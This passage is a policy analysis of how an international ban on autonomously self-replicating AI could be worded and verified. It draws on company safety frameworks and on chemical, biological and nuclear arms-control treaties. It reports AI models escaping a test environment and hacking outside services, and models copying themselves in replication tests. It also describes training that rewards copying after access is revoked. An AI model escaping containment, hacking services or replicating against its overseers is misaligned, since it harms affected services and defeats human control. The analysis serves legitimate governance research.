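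OpenAI has shown that a company can stop large training runs before they finish. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An incident, rather than a replication score, prompted the pause, but a capability level influenced the controls that followed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the strictest new controls applied to Astra models because they might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

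### Relaxed under pressure or replaced for good reason

Companies may have relaxed these thresholds as their models approached them. Anthropic's 2024 policy revision lengthened the test interval, dropped the fixed margin and pass mark, and removed the automatic consequence for replication. It came shortly after the company had fallen short of some of its own rules. OpenAI dropped its replication limit in a document that also described its systems as "increasingly agentic".

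That document also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above medium risk.

The timing is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears. OpenAI's old limit applied only to a model that could survive in the wild, and the models of April 2025 were far from able to do that, so OpenAI dropped a limit that was not about to constrain it. Even Claude Opus 4, released a month later, rarely succeeded against Palisade's weak targets. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also concludes that Anthropic did not clearly change its policy on the original threshold, though the company may have chosen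 a bad proxy test.

The other explanation is that replication was a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's 2023 text supports this. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that a level 3 model would probably be unable to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security around its own weights. The main worry was that someone would steal the model and misuse it. Anthropic's decision a year later that such a model did not need level 3 protection followed partly from what it had already written.

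The 2024 revision was also stricter in one way. It required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the remaining thresholds, or else treat the model as though it had crossed them.

If a threshold is too low, the obvious remedy is to raise it. Anthropic never turned its early idea for level 4, replication in the real world, into a threshold. OpenAI's limit was already at about that level, so it can't have been dropped for being too low. An immature threat model justifies more research, but it is a weak reason to remove the only rule that would have stopped development. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects to a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", particularly for autonomous replication.

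The remaining thresholds are not clearly better measures. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which requires estimating what the pace would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These thresholds also measure something other than replication. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, although it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out. The same model set up working copies of an open-weight model in most of Palisade's runs. A system can therefore have much of the ability needed to replicate while staying below the threshold that was supposed to matter more.

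The case that replication was a poor measure is strongest for Anthropic's 2024 decision, when the test was crude and the threshold was low, and weaker for OpenAI. Competitive pressure is clearest in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, where Anthropic acknowledges it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, but in 2026 it argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now promises to delay development in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and says it may also pause in others.

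### If an outside body owned the threshold

In these frameworks, the company that builds the model also writes the threshold, chooses the test, judges the result and can change all three. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them. Outside reviewers may criticise the company's risk reports in public, but they cannot stop a release. At OpenAI, company leaders decide after hearing from an internal advisory group. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude, in the words of their title, that "The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation". Legal duties have not fully removed the companies' control, since OpenAI wrote the loss-of-control tiers it uses under the EU Code.

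If an outside body set the threshold, the argument from competition would be weaker, because every developer would face the same limit. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. This goes further than the 2026 calls for shared thresholds, because the outside body would judge each system as well as set the standard.

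An international ban would also change what happens when a company misses a requirement. Anthropic reported its own shortfalls, judged that they posed minimal risk and rewrote some of the rules it had missed. An inspectorate might well have excused a test that was three days late. It would have had more reason to object to the missing margin, and it could have required Anthropic to keep running the old test until the company had shown that a replacement worked.

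Putting an outside body in charge of the tests could also make them worse. Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often, and an international council would almost certainly be slower than a company board. One solution is to let the inspectorate's technical staff change the test at short notice but leave the limit to governments. The staff would then have to show that a new test was about as demanding as the old one, because an easier or harder test could in effect move the limit without a vote.

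Changing the owner would not make the results clearer. By 2026, Anthropic had found that some models were clearly close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had crossed it. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question in biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Both companies have responded to such doubt by treating a model as over the threshold when they cannot rule out that it is. This is workable for them because the model gets stronger safeguards and stays in use. Under a ban, the same rule would outlaw every capable agent whose developer could not prove that it was unable to replicate. A grey zone like the one suggested for Palisade's test would avoid this.

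## Chemical and biological weapons treaties: prohibition by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention already use a kind of purpose wording. Neither could simply ban the materials it covers, because those materials have many peaceful uses. Vaccine makers grow some of the germs, for example, and ink makers buy some of the chemicals. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

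### Types, quantities and intentions

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A state breaks this part of Article I by holding a type or quantity of germ or toxin that no peaceful purpose would explain, and the wording doesn't mention anyone's intentions.

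The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does mention intentions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, publishes the text of Article II. It defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

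- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Tear gas can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use it against rioters but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine had contained the tear gas CS.

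The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the condition on types and quantities the "Principle of Consistency". Under this principle, an inspector can reject a stated purpose without having to determine anyone's intent. A clinic that kept tonnes of nerve agent would be in breach even if its staff sincerely wanted to do medical research.

The chemical treaty also relies on capability, because it defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its action on living things. Chlorine meets this definition, but nearly all of it is exempt because people intend to use it for purposes the treaty allows. An AI ban built the same way might read as follows.

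> **General purpose criterion for AI (illustration)** No party shall produce or keep an AI system that can replicate autonomously, except for permitted purposes, and only as long as its training tasks, rewards, data and use of computing power are consistent with those purposes.

This clause is narrower than threshold wording, because a company with a capable coding agent and ordinary training records would comply. But if no permitted purpose explained a developer's records, the developer would be in breach without further proof of its aim, so the clause is broader than the model purpose clause.

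The analogy has two weaknesses. Chemists can usually agree on whether a substance is toxic, while a model's ability to replicate depends on its harness and the test. A system that can replicate also might not stay where its developer puts it, unlike a tank of chlorine, so exempting it because of its developer's good intentions is riskier than exempting a chemical for the same reason.

### How the chemical treaty checks a purpose

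Article II covers every toxic chemical in the world, which is far more than inspectors could monitor. The treaty narrows their task in four steps:

1. *Lists.* An annex names the chemicals to monitor in three schedules. Guidance for companies from the UK government (2016) explains that the schedules roughly reflect commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains known weapons with little or no other use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must report too, because they could switch to making something else.
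2. *Declarations.* States report each year on sites that handle more than a set quantity. For Schedule 2, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives limits from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The declaration includes the site's address, the amounts and what the chemical is for. States must also declare planned work before the year begins, and any extra work at least five days before it starts.
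3. *Routine inspection.* Larger sites receive inspectors. For Schedule 2, the OPCW gives the state at least 48 hours' notice, and the limits for inspections are ten times those for declarations. For Schedule 3, a site must declare production above 30 tonnes and can expect inspections above 200, according to the treaty text published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors look at records and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals.
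4. *Challenge inspection.* A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect "any facility or location" there, whether or not anyone has declared it. The phrase comes from a US regulation, CustomsMobile's *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*.

The schedules and quantities determine only who must report and where inspectors go, not who has broken the treaty. An unlisted chemical, or a quantity too small to declare, is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

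### An example with ink solvent

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in inks and an ingredient for making sulfur mustard, a blister agent, according to *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*. It is in part B of Schedule 2, so a plant that uses more than 1 tonne a year must declare it, and one that uses more than 10 tonnes can expect routine inspections. The table applies these limits to four invented plants, assuming each plant's use stays the same from year to year.

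| Yearly use | What it is for | Declaration required | Routine inspection | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 tonnes | Ink | No | No | Yes |
| 4 tonnes | Ink | Yes | No | Yes |
| 14 tonnes | Ink | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 tonnes | Mustard | No | No | No |

Suppose that the largest plant began the year with 2 tonnes in its tanks, bought 15 tonnes and recorded using 14 tonnes in ink. Inspectors can calculate how much should be left:

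2 + 15 − 14 = 3 tonnes

If inspectors find only 1 tonne, the plant has to account for the other 2. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a spill or a faulty gauge. Inspectors can check the waste area and compare the plant's ink output with its recipe without first asking what the manager wanted. Trade figures provide another check, because each state reports its imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals by country, and a buyer's figures should match the seller's.

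The system's main weakness is that it can miss small plants. The plant that makes mustard gas uses too little thiodiglycol to have to declare it, so inspectors would probably need a tip-off and a challenge inspection to find it. A state could also divide a larger programme among several such plants. The ink makers, however, can keep using thiodiglycol as a solvent. The largest must keep records and accept up to two inspections a year, each limited to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, but this is much less of a burden than a ban on the solvent.

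### A purpose ban without inspectors

The British draft of the biological treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the programme became by far the largest any nation has undertaken.

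The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make germ weapons if war approached, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Even inspectors would have struggled to apply a test of types and quantities to plants that could make weapons but stored few.

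The decisive evidence came from the director of one of the main facilities, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure. Talks on access to the Russian military's laboratories broke down in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

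The treaty's wording was adequate for this case. Gorbachev did not argue that the programme was peaceful or that the treaty allowed it. Other states had no way to show that the programme existed.

Without inspectors, states that have done nothing wrong also have no good way to clear themselves. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* warns that the treaty is drifting towards "an arena for political accusations". It cites a Russian envoy's accusation in May 2026 that Germany was running a military biological programme in Ukraine, which an inspectorate could have investigated.

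The chemical treaty has a much better record. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it had 193 member states in December 2025, and the OPCW completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. Inspection explains only part of this success. The owners had declared these stockpiles as weapons, so inspectors had to count them and verify their destruction, but not infer their purpose. The United States also destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 without treaty inspectors. Inspection is better tested against a state that hides its weapons.

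### Syria and the unused inspection

Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors noticed that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They have identified 26 issues with it since 2014 but had resolved only seven by March 2026.

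Much of the recent progress followed Assad's fall in December 2024. Syria's new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites and gave them 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. In May 2026 the authorities found leftover munitions and raw materials from the hidden programme. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

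Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Assad's former programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit, and when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. An AI developer could delete a model's weights in minutes and leave much less evidence behind.

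The OPCW also took more than nine years to assign blame for a chemical attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. In January 2026 it published its finding that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chemical cylinder there. The investigation took less than two years, but it began more than seven years after the attack. An AI inspectorate this slow could still deter governments, but it could not stop copies that spread within hours.

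The OPCW depends on its members to start investigations. When allegations of chemical weapons use emerged in Sudan, its head said it had no authority to investigate on its own initiative. Challenge inspections were supposed to let any member compel an inspection, but no state is known to have requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Governments may hold back because a request could expose their intelligence sources and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them.

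Members also control the OPCW's funding. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and it warned that it might have to pause its work in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An AI inspectorate would have a similar problem if its largest contributor were also home to the companies it inspected.

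### Training records as types and quantities

No AI treaty uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's method, so applying it to self-replication is an inference. The "types" could be the tasks, data and reward definitions a developer uses in training, and the "quantities" could be the amount of training and computing power used for each. The table gives the rest of the comparison.

| Chemical evidence | Possible AI counterpart | What it could reveal |
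|---|---|---|
| Type of chemical | Training tasks, data and reward definitions | Which behaviour the developer encouraged |
| Quantity | Number of practice runs and amount of computing power | Whether copying was central or incidental |
| Declared use | Declared product | Which tasks an inspector should expect |
| Stock and production records | Computing logs | Whether the developer left out a training run |
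| Another country's trade figures | Chip sales and cloud bills | Whether the logs cover all the computing power |
| Samples | A replication test | Whether the model has skills that the records do not explain |

Suppose a company declares that it is building an agent to manage customers' databases, and trains it on a million practice tasks. The declared product might explain 20,000 tasks that involve installing AI models on servers, since some customers run AI models alongside their databases. But it wouldn't explain 200,000 tasks that reward the agent for starting a copy of itself on a new machine after the owner has revoked its access. An inspector could reasonably infer from those tasks that the company was aiming at replication, even without a memo saying so.

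Computing logs allow a calculation like the one for the ink solvent. A company that runs 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours available. If its logs account for only 600,000, it has to explain the other 120,000. Some will be idle time and failed runs, but a large training run would be hard to hide.

A small training run would be easy to hide. In the earlier example of teaching an open-weight model to replicate, the training took 20 minutes on 16 H100 chips at full speed, or about 5 chip-hours. Even a hundred times as much would be less than 0.1% of the company's total, well within the error of any such calculation. In this respect AI is more like biology, where a small culture can grow into a large one. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on the type of training, because they could often learn little from the quantity.

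The type of training can be ambiguous too, because tasks that teach self-replication also teach ordinary agent skills. A tonne of thiodiglycol that goes into ink can no longer become mustard gas, so inspectors can look for diversion by comparing what came in with what went out. Skills don't get used up, so if a model copies itself using skills it learned for customers' work, the records will show no discrepancy.

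The chemical treaty has a rule for unwanted by-products that might help here. A plant does not count as a weapons factory if a Schedule 1 chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3% of the total product, and if the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. An AI ban could allow replication ability that emerges from ordinary training if the developer declares it and accepts inspection. But ability isn't a percentage of a model's output, so drafters would probably have to replace the 3% with a test score and would face the same difficulties as with L.

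Developers can also rewrite their records. A chemical company that falsifies its books has to make them match its tanks, its suppliers' invoices and perhaps another country's export figures. Training records have fewer outside checks, and someone can change the description of a reward in seconds. Two precautions would make falsification harder:

- The developer could send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its records every day during training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so later editing would show. It would not expose records that were false from the start.
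- Inspectors could pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it from a saved copy of the model and compare the result with the next saved copy. A large difference would suggest that the logged tasks were not the ones the developer used. This takes computing power and access to the weights, and it can't reveal a separate run that the developer never logged.

The secret programme described earlier would probably keep separate records, or none. Finding it would take a whistleblower or foreign intelligence, followed by something like a challenge inspection. A treaty could require a few such inspections each year at randomly chosen data centres, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

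Agent researchers would find this approach much easier to comply with than a threshold. A team that trained an agent for server work would have to declare large projects and keep good records, but a surprising test result would not put it in breach. The main drawback would be having to disclose confidential information, since reward definitions and training tasks are among a company's most valuable information. The chemical treaty addresses a similar concern through a confidentiality annex and agreements with individual sites on how inspections run.

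The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a useful model for safety research. It permits work on protection against chemical weapons, and a state may have a single small-scale facility to make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. An AI ban could similarly let each state license an isolated laboratory to train replicating systems for defensive research and testing. The license would also cover the fine-tuning that thorough elicitation requires. One laboratory per country would be easier to guard but might shut out independent researchers, so drafters might prefer a few licensed sites with room for visitors.

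### Methods that do not exist yet

The best argument for purpose wording is that it covers methods nobody has invented yet. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), says the general purpose criterion keeps the chemical ban comprehensive as science and technology develop.

In February 2026, five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a Central and South American frog. Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. Schedule 1 names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so a ban limited to that list would have missed epibatidine. The head of the OPCW replied to the governments that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm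 people. The treaty therefore covered epibatidine without an amendment.

A purpose clause for AI would similarly cover training methods that appear years after its adoption. But this is less of an advantage than in chemistry, where the obvious alternative is a list of known substances. A threshold clause would also cover new training methods, because it applies to what the finished system can do. However, its test can become outdated. A test built around large servers could miss a small model that spreads across television boxes, while a purpose clause would cover that model if its developer had aimed at replication. Purpose wording therefore has a clear advantage if the test annex is neglected, but a much smaller one if experts keep the annex up to date.

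The main objection to purpose wording is that it lets the accused describe its own aims. Even under the chemical treaty, the people who handle a chemical are the first to declare what it is for. Inspectors can then check that declaration against tanks, invoices and trade figures. An AI developer with a plausible product and tidy records would be much harder to contradict, especially if inspectors gave "aimed at" its most lenient reading and accepted the developer's declared purpose.

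A short list of forbidden training tasks would make the ban depend less on the developer's stated purpose. It could include rewarding a system for starting copies of itself without permission, or for keeping them running after someone tries to shut them down. These tasks have almost no commercial use, so they would be the counterpart of Schedule 1. Anyone who used them without a licence would be in breach, whatever purpose they declared.

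A developer could try to get around the list by teaching each step separately, with file transfers in one task and software installation in another, and then prompting the model to combine them. The chemical treaty closes a similar loophole by covering precursors as well as finished weapons. That works because only some chemicals are useful precursors, and inspectors can track the most important ones. But the component skills of replication are ones server administrators use every day, so a list that included them would cover most agent training.

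## Nuclear test limits: prohibition by measured yield

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit the size of nuclear test explosions. Each could estimate the size from outside the other's territory, and neither had to judge the aims of a test. The treaty is the closest precedent for the threshold clause, but it took sixteen years to enter into force, largely because the two sides disagreed about the measurements.

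### A limit of 150 kilotons

The two countries signed the treaty in July 1974. It forbids underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had an estimated yield of 13 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

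Weapons work continued below the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, found that the test treaties had not reduced the number of tests or prevented new types of warhead. A replication threshold would probably have a similar effect. Agent research could continue freely below L, but developers could also improve each of the skills involved until a system needed only a small further improvement to exceed L.

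### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away record them. Analysts usually start with P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. From each station's record they calculate a magnitude, *m*:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *B*

Here *A* is the size of the wave in nanometres, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *B* corrects for distance. Analysts average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result into a yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

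log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in yield. Adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by a third.

The formula works for Nevada but not for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, and it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces stronger waves there. Seismologists call the difference the magnitude bias and subtract it before applying the Nevada formula.

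Evernden and Marsh put the bias at about 0.45. If they were right, a lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of 6.15, compared with 5.70 for the same yield in Nevada. The table shows the yield an analyst would calculate from a magnitude of 6.15 using different corrections for the bias.

| Correction for bias | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.15 | 550 kilotons |
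| 0.20 | 5.95 | 310 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.80 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.70 | 150 kilotons |

The US government chose a correction of 0.2 in 1977. On these figures, that correction would have made a lawful test look twice as large as the treaty allowed.

Even with the right correction, estimates vary at random. In the 1980s US officials described their uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Testing at 300 kilotons would still have been risky for the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and that the chance of three in a row all measuring that low was about 1 in 64,000.

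Those odds assume random errors. A state can exploit a constant error that makes all its tests look small, but it cannot plan around random errors, because the next one may make its test look larger. Estimating the bias correctly was therefore more important than reducing the random variation.

### The argument over Soviet tests

In 1976 both countries said they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. Over the following years, the magnitude of the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, and in March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

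One argument for this view was that the Soviet Union must have tested up to the limit at first and later gone beyond it. But it may have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site it had used for all its large tests before 1976.

The seismic evidence also counted against the accusation. Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so they give a separate estimate of yield. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times those from surface waves. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, which covered tests from 1976 to 1982, also found a large bias.

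Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be higher, so a few high estimates are weak evidence of cheating.

The critics of the accusation disagreed about the exact yields. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk, and thought that rock properties or slight errors in the formula might explain the excess over the 150-kiloton limit. Sykes and colleagues, whose calculations the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, used a smaller bias and a different calibration, and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest. Evernden was not a neutral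 judge, because he had helped discover the bias and was angry that the government had ignored it. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

### Measuring at the test site

Seismologists could determine the bias if they knew the yield of at least one Soviet explosion from another method. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and equipment at the surface records how fast this happens. The rate indicates the yield because a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, although an error of one metre in the distance between the holes could change the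 estimate by about 50 kilotons.

By this time the treaty was in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon calls it in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Later seismic analysis put the Soviet explosion at about 112 kilotons and the bias at about 0.35. That bias is lower than Evernden and Marsh proposed, but it supports their main complaint that a correction of 0.2 was too small.

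In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, it provides for seismic monitoring, on-site inspection for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and shock-wave measurements for those above 50. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so the two governments never had to use the protocol to resolve a dispute over a Soviet explosion.

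Inspectors gained access to tests at less than a quarter of the legal yield limit. An AI treaty could similarly give inspectors access to a system once its developer forecasts a score above a threshold set well below L.

The treaty could also require calibration. If one country's testing institute has a better harness than another's, its scores will be consistently higher, and extra runs will not remove the difference. Both institutes could test the same few open-weight models and compare their results. Calibration would work less well here than it did for explosions, because a harness may help one model much more than another.

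Drafters should also agree in advance how accurate the test must be. In 1974 American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough. After CORRTEX became available, the acceptable factor dropped to 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought officials had chosen the figure to match the new method. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly keep demanding a better test than the one that exists.

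### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a device that should yield 145 kilotons but turns out to be more powerful. Soviet negotiators raised this problem in the spring of 1974, and the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

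This understanding applies only to explosions that actually exceed 150 kilotons, but an outside observer often cannot distinguish them from lawful explosions whose seismic estimates are too high. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, an estimate of 160 kilotons would not justify an accusation, but one of 180 to 190 would.

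The two governments did not define "slight", and a cheating state could describe an occasional small excess as an accident. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore advises against setting a limit at a yield where a slightly larger test would be especially valuable. Purpose also matters again because the excess must be "unintended", so a 155-kiloton test is excusable only if its designers expected a lower yield. But nobody has to prove what they expected each time, because the yearly allowance would not cover a state that had five such accidents in a year.

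A similar rule could protect an AI developer who crosses the limit by accident.

> **Unintended crossing (illustration)** A developer whose system exceeds level L does not breach this treaty if the developer did not expect the result, reports it within three days, stops training the system, and deletes or secures every copy. A developer may rely on this rule once a year.

The conditions are stricter than those of 1974 because an explosion is over at once, while a model above L can keep running. In the accidental crossing described earlier, the company would have to withdraw its agent from several thousand customers, but it would not have broken the treaty. A developer who had already published the weights could not secure every copy and would lose the protection, which would be a good reason to test thoroughly before publication.

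The illustration leaves out "slight" because AI developers' predictions can be off by much more than bomb designers'. After a jump like the one Claude models made on Palisade's test, a developer who honestly expected to stay below a 25% limit could reach three times that limit.

The rule would reduce the chilling effect on agent research, because a team that trained a surprisingly capable server agent would lose the model but not face punishment. It would also create a loophole, because a country with forty laboratories could have forty excusable crossings a year. A single allowance for the whole country would prevent this, but a careful laboratory's rivals might use it up first.

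### The same limit for peaceful explosions

In the 1970s both countries still considered using nuclear explosions for civilian work, such as building harbours and canals. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty covered only weapons tests. If peaceful explosions had stayed exempt, a state could have fired a 500-kiloton device and called it an excavation project.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls peaceful nuclear explosions "technically indistinguishable" from military ones. Seismic waves can be used to estimate an explosion's size but not its purpose. Even an explosion for a genuine canal project could teach weapon designers something about large devices.

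The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 solved this problem by applying the same limit, 150 kilotons, to each explosion outside the weapons test sites. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons. The United States did not submit the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to the Senate until the 1976 treaty was ready. According to FAS, an agreed statement listed some activities that did not count as peaceful, so purpose still mattered slightly, but a peaceful purpose could not raise the limit for a single explosion.

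The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, exempts chemicals meant for peaceful use. AI training is closer to a nuclear explosion, because inspectors cannot trace a skill into a product as they can a chemical. A limit on capability is easier to enforce than a limit on purpose when the lawful and forbidden activities produce the same capability.

Ignoring purpose would mean giving up much more in AI, however. Peaceful nuclear explosions brought no significant benefits, as NTI notes, so the two governments gave up little. A replication limit with no exception for peaceful uses would ban a useful server agent along with a malicious one, and the useful agent's developer would have no defence. Licences for supervised commercial use could reduce this loss, but regulators would then have to assess purposes again.

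### A ban that states no yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted by KRDO), regardless of purpose or yield. The treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force. 44 particular states must ratify it first, and nine of them have not, including the United States, Russia and China (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*).

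Because the treaty states no yield, governments need a shared understanding of what counts as an explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, an interpretation known as the "zero-yield" standard. In such a reaction, each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. Experiments that stay below that point are lawful, but a test just above it may release so little energy that distant seismometers cannot detect it.

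The United States has accused Russia of conducting tests of this kind. In February 2026 it also accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. It alleged that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means firing the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic waves. A US official cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan and called it a probable explosion.

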